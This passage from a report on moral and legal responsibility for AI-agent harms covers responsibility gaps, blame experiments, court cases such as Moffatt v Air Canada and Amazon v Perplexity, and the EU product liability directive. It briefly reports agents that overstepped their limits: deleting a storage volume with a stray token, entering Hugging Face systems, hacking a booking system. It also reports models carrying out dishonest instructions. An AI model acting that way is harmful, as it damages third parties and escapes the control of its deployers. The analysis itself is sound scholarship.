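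This leaves a smaller gap, consisting of harms of a kind that nobody could reasonably have foreseen and that happened even though everyone took proper care. Such harms may be more common with learning machines, but they also occur without them. Matthias himself describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle into a hole on Mars during a sandstorm, and says that nobody is responsible for the loss.

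### Responsibility for deployment and responsibility without fault

An obvious reply to Matthias is that whoever chooses a learning machine for a job is responsible for what it does. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) considers this reply and points out that legal responsibility for agents and machines depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions people took. Moral blame seems to depend on the same things. A storage company that lets an agent delete accounts without an undo period deserves blame for skipping an easy precaution. If the company took every reasonable precaution, it isn't blameworthy merely for using an agent.

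Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that even a careful deployer owes the victim something. He calls this strict moral answerability. A person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they were not at fault.

His main example, borrowed from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be callous of him to say the death has nothing to do with him. The parents can ask him what happened and what care he took, and he owes them at least a short reply.

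Kiener explains this duty with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that when we fail to do what we had reason to do, the reason remains and now supports doing the next best thing. A parent who can't take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. For the driver, who failed to prevent the death, the next best thing includes answering to the parents.

If a driverless lorry hits someone, many people may be in the driver's position, including the engineers, testers, compliance officers, designers of the warning display and the user. Kiener therefore sees an abundance of responsibility in such cases, whereas Matthias saw a gap.

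Kiener acknowledges that most philosophers don't accept this as a form of moral responsibility. David Shoemaker, for example, denies that the lorry driver is answerable, because the accident reflects nothing about his judgement. Kiener also addresses a slightly different question from Matthias's, which was who deserves blame. A person who is answerable without fault doesn't deserve blame, but the victim gets an explanation, which victims of automated decisions often lack.

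### Many hands

When dozens of people are answerable, each can blame the others. Helen Nissenbaum described this problem in 1996 as one of four barriers to accountability in computing, which Elish (2019) summarises in *Moral Crumple Zones*. The first is "many hands", where so many people contribute to a system that nobody can tell who is responsible. The second is treating bugs as inevitable, as a company does when it excuses an agent's mistake because "models sometimes do that". The others are blaming the computer and letting companies own software without being liable for it.

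Nissenbaum illustrated the problem of many hands with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Because several programmers and executives were involved with the machine, it was hard to tell what each had done.

A responsibility gap exists when nobody meets the conditions for blame. In the problem of many hands, several people may meet them, but outsiders can't tell who. Good records and clearly assigned duties can solve the problem of many hands but can't close a responsibility gap. AI agents make both problems more likely. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists what may shape a single action, including the system's standing instructions, the user's request, the model's own text, tool results and messages from other agents. Shapira and colleagues add that responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers when agents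 trigger one another's behaviour.

Some philosophers accept that control is shared but argue that people can still be responsible for the whole. Danaher (2022) reports in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that Sven Nyholm compares people who direct machines to supervisors, who can be responsible for a subordinate's work without controlling each movement. The comparison holds only if the person really supervises the machine, which experiments can partly test.

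### Denying the gap, or accepting it

Daniel Tigard rejects the whole debate in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. In Danaher's summary, the argument considers two possibilities. If we can trace a harm to people, they are responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame either, then it is a mistake to demand someone to blame, and there is still no gap.

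The second half of this argument is sound for blame, but victims also want other things. Danaher cites a European Commission report that distinguishes between having nobody to blame, nobody to explain the harm publicly, and nobody to pay for it. A customer whose archive an agent has deleted may accept that nobody deserves blame, but she would still be without her archive, compensation or an explanation.

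Danaher thinks we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap when we face tragic choices, in which two obligations conflict and neither cancels the other. A doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50, fails one whatever she does. People cope by persuading themselves that there was a right answer, by passing the decision to someone else, or by deciding and living with it. If the doctor passes the decision to a colleague, the colleague bears the burden, but a machine would not feel it. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, describes this as the main advantage of delegating to an algorithm, since the psychological burden no longer falls on a few people.

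Someone still has to give the machine a rule, such as saving as many years of life as possible, and that person faces the doctor's dilemma for every case the rule covers. Danaher accepts that some designs make the burden heavier. He also deliberately limits his argument to conflicts of duty, so it gives us no reason to welcome a responsibility gap when an agent deletes a paying customer's archive, because no duties conflicted in that case.

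### Making the AI itself answerable

Another way to close the gap is to hold the machine responsible. Leibo and colleagues regard personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that communities confer for practical reasons. On this view, an AI could be subject to sanctions, such as a court seizing its funds, without having a vote, just as a tenant can use land without being entitled to sell it. The AI need not be conscious, but it needs a stable identity, such as an entry in a register or a cryptographic address, so that people can find it and enforce its duties.

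One objection is that a machine can't be morally accountable. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a paper arguing that accountability means being able to justify an action, and that a machine can supply only the causal history of what it did. A human involved in developing or using the machine must therefore justify its actions. An agent's own written explanation, like the one at PocketOS, is too unreliable to replace that human justification.

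Punishment is also hard to apply to something that can't suffer. This is less of a problem for Leibo and colleagues, because seizing an agent's money compensates the victim even if the agent can't suffer.

The more serious practical worry is that a company could run a risky service through an agent that owns almost nothing and let the agent take the blame. Arresting a ship works because the ship is valuable. The proposal is therefore most attractive when an agent has no traceable owner, and least attractive when a company profits from the agent and could pay.

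### How people divide blame

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments with British and American participants recruited online. In each, participants read a short story in which a user and an AI system contribute to the hacking of bank accounts, then rated each party's blame from 0 to 100, along with how far it caused the loss and could have foreseen it.

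In the first experiment, with 50 participants, a user asked an AI to make money and the AI decided to hack accounts. Participants blamed the AI more than the user (78 against 45). The second experiment, with about 160 participants, varied who chose the goal and the means. The third, with another 160, swapped the roles of person and machine. The effect size in the table is the average difference between a participant's two ratings, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

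| Story | Person's blame | AI's blame | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person orders the hacking, AI carries it out | 87 | 47 | 0.96 |
| Person asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 | 0.48 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 | 0.44 |
| AI orders the hacking, person carries it out | 87 | 57 | 0.73 |
| AI asks for money, person chooses hacking | 94 | 26 | 1.80 |

The first story is a case of misuse, and the next two are cases of misalignment, in which the AI does something its user didn't want. Participants mostly blamed whoever chose the crime, but they blamed people more than AIs. They gave a person who chose hacking a blame rating of 94 and an AI that made the same choice a 74. Giving the AI control of the goal as well as the means made almost no difference.

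The fourth experiment added a developer to the stories. In the misuse story, the developer's own tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants rated the user's blame at 88, the developer's at 78 and the AI's at 49. They judged the developer about as harshly in the misalignment story, where the developer had skipped the tests. Adding a developer lowered the ratings of the user but hardly changed those of the AI. Participants evidently saw no responsibility gap, since they blamed the developer even when the AI had chosen the crime.

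In the fifth experiment, the story described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the user's blame rating fell to 28, from 50 in the earlier experiment. The user gave the same instruction and had the same knowledge in both versions, so the two ratings can't both be fair. Such results can't settle how much blame anyone deserves, but they do help predict what jurors may think because, as Carro and Lagnado note, legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense.

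All five experiments used variations on one fictional crime, and earlier studies of other situations gave mixed results. In research on driverless cars that Carro and Lagnado cite, people blamed the system more than the human. In a farming scenario, they blamed a robot less than a person who made the same decision.

People may judge differently when they don't know who made the mistake. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, using four experiments with 1,801 participants in total. Participants read about a bank team that had made a harmful error, such as discriminating against loan applicants. The team consisted of an employee and either an AI or a second person, and the story didn't show which of the two was at fault.

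Participants held the employee more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when the teammate was human. The difference was between 7 and 14 points on a 100-point scale, with effect sizes from 0.24 to 0.71. The difference appeared even when participants imagined themselves as the employee, although people usually prefer to blame somebody else. In the first experiment, they rated their own responsibility at 48 with an AI teammate and 41 with a human one.

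Nyilasy and colleagues found that perceived autonomy explained the effect, since participants thought the AI had less freedom to act than a person. Participants' beliefs about whether the AI had a mind did not explain it. The researchers did not register their analyses in advance, so they could have chosen favourable ones, but the results were in the same direction in all four samples.

These results are compatible with those of Carro and Lagnado. People blame the AI when a story makes clear that it chose the crime, but assume that the human was in charge when they have to guess who chose it.

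### The moral crumple zone

That assumption can be unfair to people who work with automated systems. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had limited control over. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs impact to protect the driver, but here the technology's reputation is protected at the expense of the nearest human operator.

In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant made an accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps. The control room had no direct display of the cooling water level, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed human error.

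Rules can also put the blame on a human operator. Under the certification standards Elish describes, an aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If it does so and the handover still goes wrong, only the pilot counts as having failed.

Operators are not always blamed for accidents with automated machines. By the time the Therac-25 accidents became widely known, investigators had spent months on the causes, and newspapers blamed the computer. Patients' complaints of pain had been the technicians' only sign that the machine had malfunctioned.

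The Tempe crash is a good test of the idea because Elish wrote about it before prosecutors had charged anyone. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, were possible. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded not guilty and had denied using her phone, according to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, as NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports.

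Much of this fits Elish's account. Uber had switched off the car's emergency braking, which experts expected would have stopped the car in time, and relied on a lone operator to make up for it. But Vasquez could steer and brake, and her job was to watch the road. She had real control over the car in the last seconds before the crash, though not over the design that made safety depend on her attention. The NTSB's report also listed Uber's failings alongside hers, so it did not shield the company. Vasquez probably deserved some blame, but a criminal case about her conduct could not deal with the rest of the blame.

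### Whether supervisors catch mistakes

Blaming a supervisor for missing a machine's error is fair only if an ordinary person in that position would have caught it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, makes people less likely to catch errors. So does approval fatigue, which sets in when someone has to confirm so many actions that they stop reading them.

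Elish reviews human-factors research showing that pilots generally become less aware of what is happening as automation increases, that their manual skills fade, and that people are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency. Google's driverless-car programme gave up on designs that rely on such a handover because it could not make them work reasonably well. Baum, Kiener and colleagues add in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) that attention drifts over time and anomalies come to look normal.

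Most of this evidence comes from cockpits and control rooms. It is a good reason to expect lapses in people who approve an agent's actions, but it doesn't show how many errors they will miss. Suppose an agent handles 40 messages an hour and gets one in a hundred wrong. Over an eight-hour day, it makes about three mistakes in 320 messages. A supervisor who catches 90% of them misses roughly one every three days, while one who catches half misses between one and two a day. At 30 seconds a message, the review takes two hours and 40 minutes a day. A deployer could measure the actual catch rate by planting known errors among the messages.

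Baum and colleagues think approving each action defeats the purpose of having an agent. In their alternative, the user sets rules, limits and conditions for escalation before the agent starts. The agent then works alone unless it meets one of those conditions, and afterwards the user inspects the logs and improves the rules. For example, a research leader might tell the agent that answers her email to refer any message about unpublished work to her.

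Under this scheme the user is answerable for the rules in Kiener's sense, even if she wasn't at fault. That is fairer than holding her responsible for the 317th message of the day, since she had time to think about the rules. The scheme can still fail if she forgets a rule, if the system misinterprets or disobeys one, or if she doesn't read the logs. It is a philosophical proposal, and only trials could show whether people who use it miss fewer errors.

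### Whether delegation makes people less honest

Someone who delegates a task can also be the source of the wrongdoing. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants instructed machines to do tasks in which cheating paid. According to the preprint, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, participants asked for more cheating when they could pick examples for the machine to learn from, or set it a broad goal, instead of spelling out what they wanted.

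The effect appeared both when participants chose to delegate and when they had to, so it cannot be explained solely by dishonest people being more likely to choose delegation.

In further experiments, participants wrote plain-language instructions for either a language model or another person. They didn't consistently ask the models for more cheating, but the models were far more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions tailored to the task reduced this compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. Replacing an employee with an AI agent can therefore remove the employee's willingness to refuse, an unrecognized safeguard.

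A person who sets a broad goal in the hope that the machine will cheat has both control and foresight, so there is no responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. Observers may still judge that person leniently. In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, users who ordered the crime received a blame rating of 87, while users who only asked for money received 50. The lower rating may be fair, since those users had no bad intentions. Someone who gives the same instruction expecting fraud doesn't deserve that leniency, but observers can't identify such a user from the instruction alone.

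## How courts apply existing liability law

Someone who has suffered harm must choose a recognised type of claim and prove each of its elements against a person or company. The court decides whether they have done so, which is a narrower question than who deserves blame. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* explains that AI systems have no legal personality under English law, so they can't be liable. None of the courts in the cases below treated software as a defendant.

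A claimant can bring a claim against a developer or deployer under contract, negligence, product liability, agency or computer-intrusion law. Each of these areas of law has an element that lawyers developed with human decisions in mind and that is harder to prove when a learned component decides. Six cases show how courts have handled software that acted, or that only produced text that someone relied on.

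| Case | What the software did | Stage of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Quoine v B2C2 (Singapore) | Acted: traded cryptocurrency under written rules, without any learned component | Final appeal judgment, February 2020 |
| Moffatt v Air Canada (Canada) | Produced text: gave a customer wrong information | Small-claims judgment, February 2024 |
| Mobley v Workday (US) | Allegedly acted: screened out job applicants | Preliminary rulings, July 2024 and May 2025 |
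| Benavides v Tesla (US) | Acted: steered a car whose driver wasn't watching | Jury verdict, August 2025, which the trial judge refused to overturn in February 2026 |
| Google's AI summaries (Germany) | Produced text: wrote false search summaries | Judgment, June 2026 |
| Amazon v Perplexity (US) | Acted: browsed and shopped in users' accounts | Preliminary appeal ruling, August 2026; the main case continues |

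### Contract, and whose knowledge counts

A contract claim can be brought only between the parties to the contract. A party can sometimes escape a contract made by mistake if the other side knew about the mistake, but that state of mind is difficult to assess when programs make the deals.

B2C2 used a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. The programmer had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, another cryptocurrency, for when the program lacked market data. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off the exchange's own price data. The exchange's software then closed out two customers' positions by buying ether from B2C2 at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms made completed trades irreversible, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

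Quoine argued that the trades were void because the customers would never knowingly have paid such a price. To win, it had to show that B2C2 knew of the customers' mistake. The majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal reasoned that a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input, has no knowledge of its own. It therefore looked at what the programmer knew, from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had set the fallback price to protect B2C2 and had not expected anyone to trade at it under a mistaken belief, so Quoine lost. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have asked what an honest trader would have thought on seeing the trades. Any such trader would have recognised an error at once.

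The majority's approach is hard to apply to a learned component. If a trained model had set the price, its developer would have chosen the training data but would never have thought about a price of 10 bitcoin. A deployer could then almost always say that nobody knew of the other side's mistake. Mance's approach avoids this problem because it doesn't require anyone to have anticipated the price.

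### Negligence and foreseeability

To succeed in negligence, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused foreseeable harm. Abungu (2026) describes foreseeability as a cornerstone of negligence that limits liability, and argues that AI strains it because systems that can find novel solutions can also cause harm in ways nobody explicitly foresaw.

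Foreseeability was straightforward in Moffatt v Air Canada, because a chatbot that answers questions about fares will obviously get some of them wrong. Jake Moffatt needed a flight after his grandmother died, and the airline's chatbot told him he could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline refused the refund because its policy, which was explained on another page of its website, did not allow claims after travel.

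British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the false statement by Air Canada's chatbot as negligent misrepresentation, which is negligence involving false statements that people reasonably rely on. It found that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The tribunal summed up the airline's defence as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. Air Canada gave no information about the kind of chatbot it used, so the tribunal never learned whether it contained a learned component. The tribunal awarded the customer about 650 Canadian dollars plus interest and fees, and its decision doesn't bind other courts.

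A German court rejected a similar defence in June 2026. According to Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, Google argued that users can check its AI search summaries and know not to trust AI blindly. The court held that Google is liable for the summaries because they are "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Schneier contrasts the summaries with ordinary search results, which point people to what others have written. An AI summary rewrites that material, much as a newspaper does, so Google has a weaker case for calling itself a mere carrier.

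If the ruling stands, Google could face a very large number of claims. Schneier cites tests that found errors in about 10% of summaries. He calculates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries every second, based on its five trillion searches a year. That calculation assumes a summary for every search, so the real number is lower. Most errors also harm nobody, but the musician Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario over a summary that falsely identified him as a sex offender.

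In both cases, a company had published false text under its own name, and the judges could hold the company to the standard they would apply if an employee had written it. Neither court had to decide how far a company must foresee the actions an agent will choose.

### Defective products

A product liability claimant has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. US courts distinguish three kinds of defect: manufacturing defects, where one item departs from its intended design; defective designs; and inadequate warnings. They are generally strictest about manufacturing defects, for which a company is liable however careful it was. For designs, they usually ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer.

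A trained network doesn't fit these categories well. If a network misreads one image in a thousand, every copy makes the same mistakes, so there is no faulty item to compare with a good one. The developer may also have known the error rate and accepted it. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. That would bring some errors under the stricter rule, but a court would still have to decide how much data is adequate.

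In Benavides v Tesla, the claimants could base their case on choices people had made. In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, on when he reached down for a phone he had dropped. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The claimants argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, that Autopilot monitored drivers' attention too weakly, and that Tesla's marketing encouraged drivers to trust it too much.

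The jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share is about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Tesla said it would appeal. Jurors don't publish their reasoning, so other courts can't learn from the verdict which arguments about Autopilot succeeded.

The percentages are a judgement, not a measurement of causation, because degrees of responsibility in Chockler and Halpern's sense do not have to add up to 100%. In this civil case, the court could assign part of the responsibility to the company, unlike in the criminal case over the Tempe crash.

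In the UK, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable without fault for physical harm from defective products. It is unclear how the Act applies to software, according to Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts*. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is consulting on changes.

### Agency

In law, an agent is a person who acts on another's behalf with their authority. A language-model agent does not meet this definition because it is not a person, but a company that sells or runs the software is a legal person and can be another company's agent.

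Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen job applications, for discrimination. Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, said that employers using the software had turned him down for more than 100 jobs. US anti-discrimination statutes apply to employers and their agents, and Workday argued that it was neither.

In July 2024, federal judge Rita Lin allowed the agency argument to proceed. She reasoned that employers had delegated to Workday the traditional hiring function of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. On Mobley's account, the software took part in the decision and did more than mechanically apply the employers' criteria. One rejection had arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had read the application. The judge saw no reason to distinguish software from human decision-makers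 here, because employers could otherwise avoid the statutes by automating.

The judge dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts showing intent, but she let his disparate impact claim proceed. A disparate impact claim requires proof that a practice disadvantages a protected group, but not proof of intent, so it is much better suited to decisions made by a learned component. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. She did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminated. The agency argument depends on the wording of the discrimination statutes, so it may not help people with other kinds of claim.

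Under a related rule called vicarious liability, an employer has to pay if an employee carelessly deletes a stranger's files at work, even if it chose and supervised the employee well. The rule depends on the employee having committed a legal wrong. An AI agent can't commit one, so a claimant has to find a person who was careless. A company that replaces the employee with an AI agent may therefore have less liability for the same mistake. Schneier argues that courts should instead treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Otherwise, companies would have a reason to replace people with machines to escape responsibility.

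### Computer intrusion and intent

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking statute, applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization, and some victims can sue under it. Amazon sued Perplexity under the Act over Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that logs in to Amazon and shops at a user's request. Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in the store, but Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic, which would have let Amazon block it.

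In March 2026, the trial judge sided with Amazon and issued an injunction. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that she thought Perplexity likely needed Amazon's permission, whatever the users had agreed to. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the injunction in August.

The appeal judges focused on who had accessed Amazon's computers. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out their account of the system:

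1. The browser on the user's own computer loads a page from Amazon.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers reply with an instruction, such as which button to press.
4. The assistant carries it out in the browser, which contacts Amazon again.

Perplexity's servers therefore never communicate with Amazon's. The judges decided that the user, not Perplexity, had used the assistant as a tool to gain access. The assistant itself could not count as an intruder because the CFAA covers access by a person, and the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. Under Amazon's interpretation, people might commit a crime by asking an assistant to shop for them.

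Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes two earlier cases that pointed in different directions. In one, the Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook, but simply assumed that the company accessed Facebook's servers. In the other, a lower court found no access by BrandTotal, whose browser extension passively collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user. Comet's assistant is more active than that extension, but neither company's servers contacted the website directly.

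The weakness of this test is that it depends on the path the requests take rather than on who makes the decisions. Perplexity's servers chose each click. If the same model shopped for the same user through a browser in a data centre, Perplexity's own machines would be contacting Amazon, and the result might be different. Wilson Sonsini therefore advises companies to avoid direct connections between their servers and other people's websites. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, law professor Eric Goldman comments on McCarthy (2026) and warns that an agent's provider may become the legally relevant actor once it does enough for its users, but that nobody knows where that point is.

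The judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and left other kinds of claims open. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but it refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed a revised complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeal judges, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Contract law may serve Amazon better, as it did LinkedIn, which failed to use the CFAA to stop hiQ from collecting public profiles but later won $500,000 and a permanent injunction after a court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

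The Ninth Circuit did not have to resolve the problem of intent. Stockopedia reports that Judge John Hinderaker asked at the hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" Perplexity argued that any intent to enter the accounts belonged to the user, and users did want the assistant to visit Amazon.

The problem is more serious when an agent enters a system that nobody told it to enter, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. If an agent is only a tool, it can't intend anything, and a person who doesn't know what it is doing doesn't intend the intrusion either. A prosecutor might show that the company knew its agents could escape, but knowing about a risk usually shows only recklessness or negligence, and the CFAA requires intentional access. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents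 about the incident. The attorneys general may have an easier case under consumer-protection or privacy law.

### The UK legal statement

The most systematic attempt to apply existing law to AI is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and academics led by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published it on July 7, 2026. The statement covers unintended harm. The draft defined AI by its autonomy, which includes an unpredictable relationship between input and output, opaque reasoning and limited user control, according to CMS's *UKJT consultation*.

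The statement is not binding, but English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, as Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* notes. The taskforce concludes that existing law can deal with most disputes over AI. Contracts will often settle who pays, and negligence law will cover much of the rest.

Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's view that it is "highly likely" that a developer, a deployer or both would be liable for harm an AI causes while acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Much depends on the system's capabilities, its level of autonomy, and how closely people supervised it or should have.

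Foreseeability is necessary for liability but usually not sufficient. The draft stated that developers and deployers are usually liable only if they were negligent, apart from exceptions such as defective products. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the final version left this position largely unchanged.

The scope of the exception depends on how broadly a court describes the act. Well before the PocketOS incident, it was foreseeable that an agent might delete data it was not asked to delete, but less foreseeable that it would do so by using a token from an unrelated file to delete a storage volume. The taskforce refers to acts of a kind, so the broader description seems closer to its meaning. Each well-publicised incident also makes it harder for later defendants to argue that a similar act was unforeseeable.

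The taskforce is more lenient about deliberate misuse. Developers and deployers are unlikely to be liable for what a bad actor does with their AI unless the AI was obviously dangerous, or they could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general-purpose the AI, the more extreme the circumstances must be for them to be liable. Victims who were careless, for example by ignoring warnings or failing to step in when errors first appeared, may receive less compensation because of contributory negligence, but it can't reduce the award to nothing.

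### One deleted archive

Suppose a museum lets an agent clear old files from its cloud storage. Among the files, the agent finds a link that gives full access to the archive of a photographer at another museum, and it deletes the archive. The photographer has no contract with the museum that ran the agent or with the developer of the agent's model.

She therefore has no contract claim against either of them. The museum may be able to recover from the developer anything it has to pay her, but only if their contract allows it. Such contracts often limit the supplier's liability.

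Her best claim is in negligence against the museum. Deleting the wrong data is a foreseeable kind of harm, and she can argue that a reasonable deployer would have restricted the agent to the museum's own folders. The type of loss is a bigger obstacle, because English law generally allows a negligence claim for purely financial loss only if the defendant assumed responsibility towards the claimant, and the museum had no dealings with her. The two sides would therefore dispute whether the deletion damaged her property or only caused her financial loss. If she kept no backup, a court might also reduce her award.

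A negligence claim against the developer is weaker because the developer didn't choose the agent's permissions. She would have a better case if the developer's own tests had shown that the model deletes things outside its task and the developer had released it without a warning.

To use the UK's product liability Act, she would have to show that it covers software and this type of loss, although a new EU directive makes claims over defective software easier from December 2026. Vicarious liability helps only if she can identify a careless employee, such as whoever set the permissions. Computer-intrusion law probably doesn't help, because the museum wanted its own files cleared and never intended to enter her archive. The CFAA's provisions on damage to data also require intentional access or intentional damage.

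If the museum did restrict the agent, test it and use a runtime check, and the agent still reached her archive in an unexpected way, she would probably bear the loss herself.

### Whether negligence law leaves victims unpaid

Lawyers disagree about whether that outcome is a defect in the law. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, argues that if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk agents pose to third parties, companies and users must consider whether negligence law is adequate. The usual alternative is strict liability, under which whoever runs the agent pays for the harm even if they were careful.

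The choice between negligence and strict liability can determine who bears a loss without changing the deployer's precautions. Suppose an agent deletes a stranger's $200,000 archive once in 100,000 jobs, for an expected loss of $2 per job, and having a person confirm every deletion would cost $5 per job. American judges often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, and by that standard a deployer who skips the confirmation isn't negligent, so the victim bears the $200,000 loss. Under strict liability, the deployer would have to compensate each victim but would still skip the confirmation, because compensation would cost only $2 per job on average.

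Strict liability would also change which precautions the deployer looks for. If a runtime check costing $1 per job could prevent the deletions, a strictly liable deployer would save money by finding it. Under negligence, the deployer has this incentive only if a court would later recognise that the check was available. The Future of Life Institute (2022) argues that judges have to set the required level of care even though the technology changes quickly and they usually know less about it than the companies do.

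Herbosch argues that AI largely resembles traditional products, and that tort law, which covers compensation for civil wrongs, needs adjustments rather than an overhaul. Uncertainty about what caused a harm already arises in medical malpractice cases, where it is often unclear whether better treatment would have saved the patient. In his view, the distinctive problems arise with very complex or opaque systems, and with systems whose benefits go largely to people other than those who pay for them. In the second case, a company that has to pay for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit may deploy less AI than would be good for everyone.

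Plaintiffs may also be able to prove negligence even when a system is opaque. Law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault without examining the data inside. That inference is easy because careful drivers rarely run red lights. It is harder when an agent does something unusual, because there is little experience of how often this happens to careful deployers. Ryan Calo, also a law professor, expects that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current US law. He thinks negligence liability can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

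Some of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. When Penningtons Manches Cooper writes that autonomy creates no liability vacuum, it means that judges can apply existing rules to every dispute. A victim can still lose under those rules, and the taskforce took no position on whether to reform them. Negligence law has always left some victims of careful people, such as careful drivers, without compensation. The case for changing it is stronger if agents cause many more harms that reasonable care can't prevent, but nobody has the incident counts needed to show that they do.

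### Disputes that never reach judgment

4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) notes that few AI liability cases have reached the courts. Those that do are not a representative sample, because companies have good reason to settle when they expect to lose, and many victims have good reason not to sue, either because their case is weak or because their loss is smaller than a lawyer's fee. For example, Uber settled with the husband and daughter of the woman killed in Tempe less than two weeks after the crash, so no court ruled on their claim.

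Larger test cases are pending. Axios counts a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance, and patients are suing health insurers for refusing care, which they attribute to AI. The same article describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a fully booked fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer from the class.

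## What statutes, bills and certification rules require

The victims in the cases above had to prove their claims, while the companies they sued usually held the evidence. Legislators can shift that burden by making a company disclose its records, having courts presume a defect that the victim can't demonstrate, abolishing a particular defence, or making the company pay even if it was careful. Aviation regulators require the developer's evidence before the aircraft flies.

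### The EU's product liability directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from December 9, 2026, and the old rules still cover earlier products. Member states must write the directive into national law by the same date.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product, alongside electricity and raw materials. Its preamble makes clear that this includes AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

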